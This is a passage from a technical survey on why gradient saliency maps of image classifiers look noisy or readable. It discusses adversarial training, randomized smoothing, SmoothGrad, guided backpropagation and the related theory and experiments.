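The gazelle map came from an ordinary image network. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared similar maps from ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They plotted the gradient of the training loss with respect to each pixel for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, only clipping extreme values and rescaling. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the image, even though nothing in the training objective refers to how a gradient looks.

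They also used the gradients to change an image step by step, raising the loss and moving well beyond the distances used in training. The result was a noisy version of the original picture for an ordinary network, but it often looked like a picture of another class for an adversarially trained one.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, asked whether this was a quirk of adversarial training. They tested randomized smoothing, which makes a network robust by averaging its outputs over noisy copies of the input:

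$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x + \epsilon)\big]$$

If one class leads by enough in this average, no change to the image within a certain distance can alter the prediction. Training on noisy images gives little protection by itself, but this classifier also averages every time it makes a prediction. Kaur and colleagues moved photographs towards a chosen class by a distance of up to 40. If spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, a change of that size shifts each value by about a tenth of its range. With the smoothed network, the resulting images resembled the chosen class. They tended to show one coherent object when the smoothing was heavy and scattered pieces of it when the smoothing was light.

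The term "perceptually aligned gradients" now covers both readable gradient maps and recognisable images made by following gradients over many steps. Such an image does not prove that any single gradient is readable, because a weak but consistent signal can add up over those steps while noise cancels out.

An unreadable gradient can have two different causes. The network's decision may depend on scattered pixels in the amounts shown, in which case the map is accurate. Or the slope at the exact image may be a poor guide to the network's behavior a short distance away. For example, the function $S(x) = x + 0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, yet its slope swings between −9 and 11. Its gradient is correct at every point but almost useless for describing the function. Theories of why robust networks have clearer maps disagree about which of these causes robust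 training removes, and some explain the clarity without either one.

### Gradients that resemble the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a linear classifier that answers with the sign of $S(x) = w^\top x$. Let $\rho(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest point with a different answer. A step of length $t$ changes the score most if it runs along $w$, and then changes it by $t\|w\|$. The shortest step that cancels the score therefore has length

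$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\delta|$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. They define the alignment of a map with its image by the same expression, with the gradient of any score in place of $w$:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x^\top \nabla S(x)|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|}$$

For this linear classifier, robustness equals the alignment between gradient and image, so making the classifier more robust must bring its gradient closer in direction to the images. Even a noisy gradient map is completely faithful to this classifier, because the gradient is its weight vector.

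Real networks depart from this in several ways. A score computed with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, splits into $S(x) = x^\top \nabla S(x) + \beta(x)$, where $\beta$ collects the effect of the network's constant terms. A network can be far from its decision boundary because of $\beta$, however its gradient points. With more than two classes, the answer also depends on the difference between two scores, while a saliency map usually shows the gradient of one. If $c$ is the predicted class, the distance to the boundary, treating the network as linear around $x$, is

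$$\tilde{\rho}(x) = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{S_c(x) - S_j(x)}{\|\nabla S_c(x) - \nabla S_j(x)\|}$$

Etmann and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, which makes networks more robust, and varied the penalty's strength. The median alignment between images and their gradient maps rose with median robustness on ImageNet, and on handwritten digits it rose and then levelled off. Within a single digit network, images that were harder to attack also had better aligned maps, but within a single ImageNet network there was no visible correlation. On ImageNet, the product $x^\top \nabla S$ was centred near zero, so maps pointed against their images about as often as along them, and alignment rose because the spread of that product increased.

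By a rough calculation, the linear formula implies very little alignment between gradient and image, even for a robust network. Wang and colleagues measured an average distance to the boundary of about 0.55 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 2.6 for an adversarially trained one. An image with 150,528 values and a root-mean-square of 0.5 has a length of about 194. For that image, linear classifiers with those distances would have cosines of 0.003 and 0.013 between gradient and image. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.0026. Even the robust gradient would be within one degree of a right angle to the image, so almost all of the map could still be noise. Alignment increases with robustness, but something else must explain why people can see a dog in some maps.

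More alignment would not necessarily be better, either. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, prove that, under a limit on the combined size of the network's gradients and constant terms, the classifier with the lowest training loss has a gradient at each training image that is proportional to that image. They also prove that this classifier is as robust as possible around each training image, among classifiers whose constant terms are limited relative to their gradients, a condition that rules out a trivial classifier that gives the same answer everywhere. In effect, the classifier in both theorems compares each input with a stored template. At a training photograph of a dog, its maps for "dog" and "cat" would both be copies of the photograph, apart from sign and scale. Both maps would be faithful, but neither would show which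 part of the picture makes it a dog. The theory applies to data too sparse for the network to learn how one example connects to the next, and in their experiments on digits this kind of alignment fell as they added altered copies of the training images.

### Sensitivity to changes that real images never undergo

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, locate the noise in directions that lead away from real images. Real photographs lie near a data manifold, a small part of the space of all possible inputs. At any image $x$, some directions, such as a gradual change in lighting, run along the manifold, and the rest lead off it toward images a camera would not produce. $P_x$ denotes the projection onto the directions along the manifold, and $P_x^\perp$ denotes the projection onto the rest.

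A network is $\rho_1$-off-manifold robust if the off-manifold part of random noise $u$ causes at most a fraction $\rho_1$ of the output change that the whole noise causes:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + P_x^\perp u) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho_1$$

Its gradient is $\rho_2$-on-manifold aligned if little of its squared length lies off the manifold:

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P_x \nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} \le \rho_2$$

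Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two properties are equivalent, with $\rho_1 = \rho_2$, as the noise shrinks to zero. Let $u$ be normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is tiny, $f(x+u) - f(x)$ is approximately $\nabla f(x)^\top u$, and the average square of this is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. Using only the off-manifold part of the noise gives $\sigma^2\|P_x^\perp \nabla f(x)\|^2$, so the two ratios are equal. If the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 4 off it, both ratios are 16/25, or 0.64. Reducing the off-manifold length to 1 lowers them to 0.1. For larger noise, the equivalence depends on how sharply the manifold curves.

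The theorem thus describes one fact in two ways. It does not explain why robust training should remove sensitivity in off-manifold directions, since the usual training methods treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation that they do not claim is rigorous. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. Shrinking the on-manifold part lowers accuracy because it makes classes harder to tell apart. Training therefore removes the off-manifold part first, which it can do without lowering accuracy because the training images never vary in those directions.

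On this account, the noise in an ordinary network's gradient map accurately reflects the network's sensitivity to changes that move an image off the data manifold, as an attacker's do. But that sensitivity plays no part in distinguishing one real photograph from another. It resembles the coordinate that Engstrom and colleagues warned about, which has a large weight but is constant in ordinary data.

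Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation of why the remaining gradient should look sensible. They divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which does not. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie in the signal, and hypothesize that people find gradients readable exactly when the gradients lie there. The artificial problem with ten thousand faint coordinates is hard to reconcile with this hypothesis. All its coordinates carry signal and no direction is off the manifold, yet most of the evidence on the best possible classifier's map looks like noise. Useful non-robust features vary with the label in real data, so they belong to the signal too. Srinivas and colleagues accept that when the whole image is signal, even the best classifier's gradient may be uninterpretable, and they expect this for tasks with many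 varied classes.

Their experiments needed a way to measure readability without a panel of viewers. They compared each network's gradient with the score of the data, $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$, which is the direction in which a small change makes $x$ a more probable image of class $y$. (This "score" is a different thing from a class score.) A diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise from images, supplies an estimate. If $D(x, \sigma)$ is its cleaned-up version of $x$ at noise level $\sigma$, then

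$$\nabla_x \log p(x, \sigma) = \frac{D(x, \sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

LPIPS then measured the resemblance between the gradient and this estimate. This standard similarity measure compares images using another network's internal activations and tends to agree with human judgements.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 to many levels of robustness, using several methods. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to estimate which directions run along the manifold. The results fell into three regimes.

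| Regime | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Resemblance of gradient to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Strong | Moderate | High | Low |
| "Bayes-aligned" robustness | Weak | Moderate | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Weak | Weak | Falls steeply | Declines |

More robustness does not always improve an explanation. Past a certain point, the network stops responding to meaningful changes in the input, and both its accuracy and the readability of its gradients decline. The same decline appeared on a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 by 64 pixel images.

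The yardstick has a weakness that bears on what these maps mean. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of the best classifier's log-probability is a difference:

$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

The score is only the first term of the difference. It includes everything that would make the picture look more like a natural photograph, such as sharper edges on a background fence, whereas the difference keeps only what favours this class over the others. A map could therefore come closer to the score by containing more of what all classes share. Srinivas and colleagues call the score a proxy, which they chose because they had no better stand-in for the ideal classifier. Because LPIPS follows human judgement, a good result on it is evidence of plausibility.

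A smaller experiment avoids both problems. It added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a known distractor, then put noise on only the digit or only the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the gap was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This supports the claim that robust training concentrates a network's sensitivity on the parts of an image that matter.

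### The gradient and the nearest decision boundary

Wang and colleagues attribute more of the noise to measuring the gradient locally. They argue that the faithful explanation of a linear classifier's decision is the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary (its normal), because the output changes fastest in that direction. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each internal unit is either on or off, and the gradient stays constant until a unit switches. The gradient at an image is therefore perpendicular to the boundary that would exist if the current linear piece extended forever.

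That boundary may not exist. Take a classifier with two inputs that answers "yes" when the score is positive:

$$S(a, b) = 3 - a + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 2) - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b - 1)$$

The gradient at (0, 0) is (−1, 0), so it assigns no importance to $b$, and extrapolating from it predicts that the answer changes at $a = 3$. But once $a$ passes 2, the second term cancels any further fall and the score stays at 1, so changing $a$ alone never alters the answer. The nearest real boundary is at about $b = 1.29$, where the gradient is (−1, −10) and $b$ matters ten times as much as $a$. The map at (0, 0) is therefore a correct derivative, but it describes the decision poorly.

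If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the gradients at $x$ and at the nearest boundary point $x'$ differ by at most $\lambda\|x - x'\|$. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work linking robust predictions to slowly changing gradients, and conclude that robust networks should have maps closer to the boundary normal. But inputs also lie farther from the boundary in robust networks, which loosens the bound. With a distance of 2.6 instead of 0.55, the bound improves only if $\lambda$ falls to less than about a fifth of its former value.

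They tested this on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. The average distance between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50. It was 2.25 for a network adversarially trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, 1.61 for one trained against changes of up to 8/255, and 0.41 for one trained against changes of Euclidean length up to 3.

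These are raw distances, which shrink whenever the gradients get shorter. Dividing every class score of the ordinary network by 21 would cut 8.48 to about 0.40 without changing any of its answers or the direction of any gradient. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) report in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* that adversarially trained ImageNet networks do have smaller gradients. The linear formula for the distance to the boundary gives a rough estimate of the effect: if the winning class leads by the same amount in both networks, a boundary 4.8 times farther away implies a gradient about 4.8 times shorter. That would leave a further factor of a little over 4, which could come from better agreement in direction or simply from smaller leads. Shorter gradients probably explain much of the fall and might explain all of it. The angle between the two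 gradients would show whether their directions also agree better, because it does not depend on their length.

Their computation also doesn't match the theory. The boundary between classes $c$ and $j$ is where $S_c = S_j$, so its normal is $\nabla S_c - \nabla S_j$. They used $\nabla S_c$ at the boundary point, which may point in a different direction.

If the trouble is that the gradient belongs to the wrong boundary, one could go to the right boundary and measure there. The boundary-based saliency map does this by taking the gradient at $x'$. Boundary-based integrated gradients goes further:

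1. Run several adversarial attacks on the image $x$ and keep the closest altered image $x'$ that gets a different answer.
2. Use $x'$ as the baseline for integrated gradients, in place of a black image.
3. Collect the gradient at points along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, and multiply by $x - x'$.

The line crosses several linear pieces, so the result combines information about several nearby boundaries. Using this line also avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline colour, which had made black or white dogs disappear from the attributions in ordinary integrated gradients.

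Wang and colleagues scored the maps against boxes people had drawn around the objects. One measure is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box. Another is the share of attribution inside the box that is positive.

| Method | Positive attribution inside the box: ordinary network | Same: robust network | Positive share within the box: ordinary network | Same: robust network |
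|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradient at the boundary | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

In the second row, the ordinary network's gradient scores no better at the boundary than at the image, which counts against the simplest version of the theory. If a map were noisy only because it pointed to the wrong boundary, taking the gradient at a real boundary should have improved the score. Wang and colleagues argue that a single piece of the boundary is too little to capture the relevant features, so they combine several.

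The jump from 0.51 to 0.87 looks impressive, but much of it follows from the formula. For a linear score $S(x) = w^\top x$, the nearest boundary point is $x' = x - S(x)\,w / \|w\|^2$, so boundary-based integrated gradients gives pixel $i$

$$(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i = S(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\|w\|^2}$$

When the score is positive, no pixel can have a negative value, whatever the classifier has learned. The map is also the square of the gradient, so strong pixels stand out more than they do in the gradient itself. A linear classifier has only one boundary, which the ordinary gradient already describes exactly, so the sharper map would add nothing. In a deep network, the method does gather new information along the path, but sharpness alone doesn't show how much.

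The boxes cannot be used to detect it either, because they measure plausibility, as any human-drawn outline does. Wang and colleagues found that some boxes missed relevant objects or enclosed too much.

### Why training against small changes to every pixel makes maps sparse

Many maps from adversarially trained networks are sparse, with a few large values and many close to zero. Lunk and colleagues trace this to the kind of attack used in training. Suppose an attacker may change every pixel value by up to $\epsilon$, a limit known as $\ell_\infty$. By the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues, the worst attack on a linear score with weights $w_i$ lowers it by

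$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

If an attack can change each input value by at most a small $\epsilon$, the worst attack raises the network's loss by about $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Training against such attacks therefore works like a penalty on that norm. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change instead, the penalty is on the gradient's Euclidean length, or $\ell_2$ norm.

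The two penalties favour different gradients. Suppose a linear classifier must raise its score by 1 when an object appears, and the object raises one pixel by 2 and another by 1. The weights must then satisfy $2w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The $\ell_1$ norm is smallest with weights 0.5 and 0, which use only the pixel that changes more, while the $\ell_2$ norm is smallest with weights 0.4 and 0.2, which use both.

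The same arithmetic changes the map in the problem with ten thousand faint coordinates, where the attacker could shift each coordinate by 0.06 but each coordinate's average link to the label was only 0.03. A positive weight $w$ on a faint coordinate gains $0.03w$ on average and loses $0.06w$ under attack, so the best defence is to give all the faint coordinates a weight of zero and rely on the visible cue, the animal's ears. Accuracy on ordinary pictures drops from about 99.95 to 95 per cent, and the noise disappears from the map. Tsipras and colleagues proved a closely related result for a linear classifier. The clear map and the earlier noisy one are both faithful, but they describe different classifiers.

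Lunk and colleagues' theorem covers networks with one hidden layer that separate two classes. As the training data and the width of the network grow and $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among those, minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, p(x)\, dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the density of the data, and $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures the complexity of $f$ in a way that corresponds to weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The proof assumes weight decay about as strong as the adversarial term, and a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual one only for particular losses. Because accuracy takes priority in the limit, the limit can explain why training picks the sparser of two equally accurate classifiers, but not why a network loses accuracy by ignoring useful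 evidence, as in the example with the ears.

In experiments on larger networks, stronger $\ell_\infty$ training lowered the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even a small $\epsilon$ did this while leaving accuracy about the same. Lunk and colleagues also counted the gradient values below fixed thresholds, but that count rises whenever all values shrink together. Their second measure, Hoyer sparsity, also rose with $\ell_\infty$ training. It compares the $\ell_1$ norm with the $\ell_2$ norm, so overall size doesn't affect it.

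Sparsity did not rise with $\ell_2$ training, which limits it as an explanation of clear maps. The robust network in the table above had $\ell_2$ training, and its input gradient still put 60 per cent of its positive values inside the boxes, against 47 per cent for the ordinary network. Sparse maps also need not be meaningful. Shuffling the pixels of a sparse map leaves it just as sparse, and a network that recognises horses by a photographer's mark in the corner could have the sparsest map.

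### Gradients that the predictions do not determine

The theories so far assume that the gradient on display has something to do with the decision. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that for the most common choice, the gradient of a class's logit, this need not be true. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit:

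$$\tilde{S}_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tilde{P}_c = \frac{e^{g} e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{g} e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

$$\nabla \tilde{S}_c(x) = \nabla S_c(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

Every probability stays the same for every input, so no test of the classifier's predictions could detect the change. But $\nabla g$ can be anything. If $g(x) = v^\top x$ and $v$ is a picture of a teapot with large enough pixel values, the map for every class, including "gazelle", will show a teapot.

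*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered the image network VGG19 so that it kept its probabilities, but heat maps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the picture showed. Heat maps computed from the softmax probabilities did not change. The problem can also arise without tampering. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs around an image but very different logit gradients.

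The shift does not affect the gradient of any quantity in which it cancels out, such as a class's probability or log probability, the loss, or the difference between two logits. The classifier decides by comparing classes, so an explanation of its decision has to compare them too. Simonyan and colleagues nonetheless preferred logits, because other classes' scores do not affect them.

This objection does not apply to the observation by Tsipras and colleagues, because they plotted loss gradients. It is a bigger problem for the images made by Kaur and colleagues, who maximised the average logit of the chosen class and reported that this gave more convincing images than using the loss. Some of what makes those images convincing may therefore come from a part of the network that has no effect on its predictions.

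Loss gradients may be unreliable too. Srinivas and Fleuret note that two networks can have nearly equal losses but very different loss gradients, just as the rippling function stays within 0.001 of a straight line but has very different slopes. The shift is a separate problem from these ripples, and a smoother network would still have it.

Logit gradients often show some structure, which is puzzling if they could look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what its images look like. If $\exp S_c(x)$ is proportional to the joint probability of the image and the class, Bayes' rule gives the softmax formula. With equally common classes, the gradient of the logit is then the implicit model's score, $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c)$. Where this model resembles the real distribution of images, the gradient map should be recognisable to a person.

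They tested the idea by training a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that pulls the implicit model towards the real distribution. Accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent, but the gradients became more structured and worked better as explanations. Pushing the implicit model away from the data had the opposite effect. They conjecture that adversarial training improves the implicit model in a similar way. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives some support for this in smoothed networks, with a theorem relating the effect of training noise on the loss to an alignment of gradients.

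On this reading, a clear logit map may mainly show what the network has learned about how gazelles look. That is information about the network, but it does not explain why the network predicted "gazelle" over "impala", since whatever the two classes share cancels in the softmax. The same concern applies to judging gradients against the diffusion model's score, because that comparison also favors gradients that reflect what images look like.

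### Whether readable gradients make a network robust

If robust training makes gradients readable, the reverse might also hold. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), Ganz, Kawar and Elad asked whether training for readable gradients makes networks robust. According to Srinivas and colleagues' summary, the three found that approximately enforcing readable gradients during training can increase robustness.

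Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, had already tried a method that uses less computation. Near an image, the smallest change that turns class $c$ into class $j$ is in the direction $\nabla S_j - \nabla S_c$. To avoid computing the first term, they dropped it, which left the negative of the saliency map. They confirmed that stepping in that direction reduced the accuracy of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They then used saliency maps to alter the training images instead of computing a new attack for every example. Robustness improved on four image datasets, and finer maps helped more. Even boxes and outlines drawn by people worked in place of the maps. Such a box is the same for every network, so it cannot faithfully explain any of them, and the improvement must come from the human knowledge it contains about where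 the object is.

Readable gradients do not guarantee robustness. A suitable choice of $g$ in the logit shift makes a brittle network's logit gradients readable without changing any of its mistakes under attack. The shift does not affect loss gradients, but a network could still have a readable loss gradient at every training image and change steeply a short distance away. Readability and robustness imply each other only in the linear case, because there $\rho(x) = \|x\|\,|\cos\delta|$ and the direction of the gradient determines the distance to the boundary.

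Experiments on the converse have to separate the look of the gradient from its size. Etmann and colleagues proposed a penalty that would increase alignment directly:

$$\lambda\Big(\|x\|^2\,\|\nabla S_c(x)\|^2 - \big(x^\top \nabla S_c(x)\big)^2\Big)$$

The penalty is zero when the gradient is parallel to the image. It is also zero when the gradient vanishes, and it falls whenever the gradient gets shorter. Shortening the gradient is a known way to make a network harder to attack, so any robustness gained from such a penalty might come from the shorter gradients, whether or not people can interpret them.

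## What is lost when an explanation method cleans up the picture

A developer who cannot retrain a brittle network can get a clearer picture by changing the explanation method. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, guided backpropagation alters the backward pass, and mask learning finds a compact region to delete. Some counterfactual methods use a second network to generate a whole new image. All four discard information, and the result may describe a different function from the one that classified the original image.

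### SmoothGrad explains a smoothed network

Smilkov and colleagues followed one pixel's derivatives along a short path from a photograph to a noisy copy that looked the same to a person. The network answered correctly at every step, yet the derivatives changed considerably, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. They argued that a local average of the derivatives would be more meaningful than their value at a single point.

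*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that this average is itself an exact gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\nabla S_c(x+\epsilon)\big] = \nabla\,(S_c * q_\sigma)(x), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $q_\sigma$ is the density of the noise, and $S_c * q_\sigma$ is a new function whose value at $x$ is the average score over noisy copies of $x$. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) uses the same identity together with a second form, known as Stein's lemma:

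$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\nabla S_c(x+\epsilon)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2}\, S_c(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

The right-hand side contains scores but no derivatives. A pixel gets a high value if the score tends to be higher when the noise brightens that pixel. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) writes the same quantity as a covariance between noisy inputs and scores, and uses this to show that SmoothGrad is equivalent to C-LIME, a method that fits a linear model to the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input.

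SmoothGrad discards variations in the score that rise and fall over distances much shorter than $\sigma$. Suppose a classifier with one input answers "yes" when $S(x) = x + 0.5\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ is positive. At $x = 0.2$ it answers "yes", but a shift of less than 0.0007 can change the answer. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the averaging multiplies the sine term by $e^{-50}$, and SmoothGrad returns a slope of 1. It returns the same slope for $S(x) = x$, which is far less brittle at $x = 0.2$ because its answer changes only after a shift of 0.2.

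For photographs, SmoothGrad averages over a wide area. Noise of 15 per cent of the pixel range moves a 224-by-224-pixel colour image a distance of about 58, roughly a hundred times the average distance that Wang and colleagues measured to an ordinary ResNet-50's decision boundary. The comparison is loose, because random noise mostly misses the directions that lead to the boundary, but SmoothGrad still samples the network's behaviour far beyond the region where adversarial examples lie.

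Whether a SmoothGrad map is faithful depends on which model is in use. SmoothGrad explains a classifier built by randomized smoothing exactly, provided it averages the gradients of the same outputs over the same noise. For an ordinary network, it explains a smoothed version of the network that nobody has deployed. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that users do not know how well such stand-in models classify.

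However, SmoothGrad does not remove everything that looks like noise, because it smooths the classifier's score as a function of the image rather than blurring the map. It leaves a linear classifier's gradient unchanged, so if the classifier had 10,000 unrelated positive and negative weights, its map would look like the same static before and after smoothing.

### Stability, fidelity and the explanation gap

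Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, looked for a benefit that might offset this loss. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps for the same test images. The 500 brightest pixels in each network's gradient map had an average overlap (intersection divided by union) of 0.061, or roughly 57 shared pixels. Smoothing doubled the overlap to 0.122, or about 109 pixels. Stronger smoothing also moved each map further from the original gradient, and they proved an upper bound on this distance that grows in proportion to $\sigma$.

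They conclude that the right amount of smoothing depends on the purpose. Someone debugging one network's mistake needs to see that network's peculiarities, while someone using networks to study a disease would rather see what independently trained networks have in common.

Mehrpanah and colleagues define an "explanation gap", the squared difference between the gradients of the network and of its stand-in, summed over the data. Because the stand-in is usually only implicit, they instead measure the difference in average spatial frequency between the gradient map and the cleaned map. Grainier maps have a higher average frequency. For a small ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowered this frequency from 0.390 to 0.286 in their units. They then trained the same architecture with a smoothed version of ReLU. Its plain gradient already measured 0.202, and SmoothGrad lowered that only to 0.196, a much smaller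 difference than in the ReLU network.

Both studies measure faithfulness as closeness to the input gradient, so the gradient scores perfectly by definition. This assumes that the gradient is a good guide, but tiny ripples can make it a poor one. The frequency measure also does not change when a map shifts sideways, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. This is a weakness too, because a map shifted fifty pixels to the left would highlight the wrong part of the photograph and still show no gap. A large gap is therefore evidence that a method has changed the map, but a map with a small gap may still be wrong.

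### Guided backpropagation and the randomisation tests

Ordinary backpropagation computes a gradient by passing a signal from the class score back to the pixels. At each ReLU unit it blocks the signal if the unit was off for this image. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is negative:

$$R^{l} = \mathbb{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;\mathbb{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $f^l$ is the unit's activation and $R^{l+1}$ is the signal from above. The extra rule discards evidence against the class. For $S(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) - 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ at $a = b = 1$, the gradient is $(1, -5)$, but guided backpropagation gives $(1, 0)$. This is the gradient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ alone, which has a score of 1 at that point, while $S$ has a score of −4.

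In any network with one hidden layer, the map is similarly the gradient of the same network with its negative output weights removed. In deeper networks, the map is generally not the gradient of any continuous function. Where the signal stops depends on which later units are on, so the map can jump from one image to the next in ways that such a gradient cannot.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of whether a method depends on the network at all. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map at each stage. They also randomised each layer on its own. Their main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 stages. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more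 than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. The guided backpropagation maps did not, however much of the network was randomized. They looked different when the network had been trained on shuffled labels, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. Guided backpropagation maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

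With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird could still be seen after several stages of randomisation, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the photograph remains visible even when the gradient is random. Many saliency maps display absolute values, which hides the changes in sign.

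Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain where the clear picture comes from. They analyse a convolutional network with random weights, in which small filters $w$ slide over patches $y$ of the image. If the weights are normal with standard deviation $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbb{1}[w^\top y > 0]\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

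The filters that respond to a patch tend to resemble it but otherwise differ at random, so averaging them recovers the patch. The ordinary gradient first multiplies each filter by an output weight of random sign, which cancels the patch too and leaves noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive output weights, so the patches no longer cancel, and together they rebuild the photograph, apart from differences in local contrast, regardless of the class being explained.

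Small filters are essential because a good average needs fewer of them. In an experiment with an untrained convolutional network, 256 filters gave a recognisable cat. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

Training makes the recovery partial. In VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, the trained convolutional layers block some patches, such as those without edges, which removes background from the map. Randomising the later, fully connected layers hardly changed the map. Nie and colleagues also adversarially altered a photograph of a panda until the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly but the guided map stayed almost the same, so the guided map cannot explain why the classification changed.

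*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), a later reply, argues that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the images, which limits what the tests prove. It uses pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and compares networks trained to name one or the other. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for trained networks differed visibly from those for random ones. This fits the finding that trained convolutional layers filter patches. When a photograph contains one prominent object, a map of its edges looks right for almost any network, trained or not.

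Passing the tests also proves little, because a map of random dots computed from the weights would change whenever the weights did without explaining anything.

### Masks that have to be smooth

Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks use the deployed network throughout and restrict the edits instead. The mask $m$ has a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep) at each point, and the search solves

$$\min_m\; \lambda_1 \|1 - m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_\tau, m))\big]$$

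The first term keeps the deleted area small, and the second penalises differences between neighbouring points of the mask. In the third, $\Phi$ replaces the deleted parts, for example with a blurred version of the image, and $f_c$ is the network's output for the class. Averaging over small random shifts $\tau$ stops the mask from relying on exact positions. The mask also has a lower resolution than the photograph.

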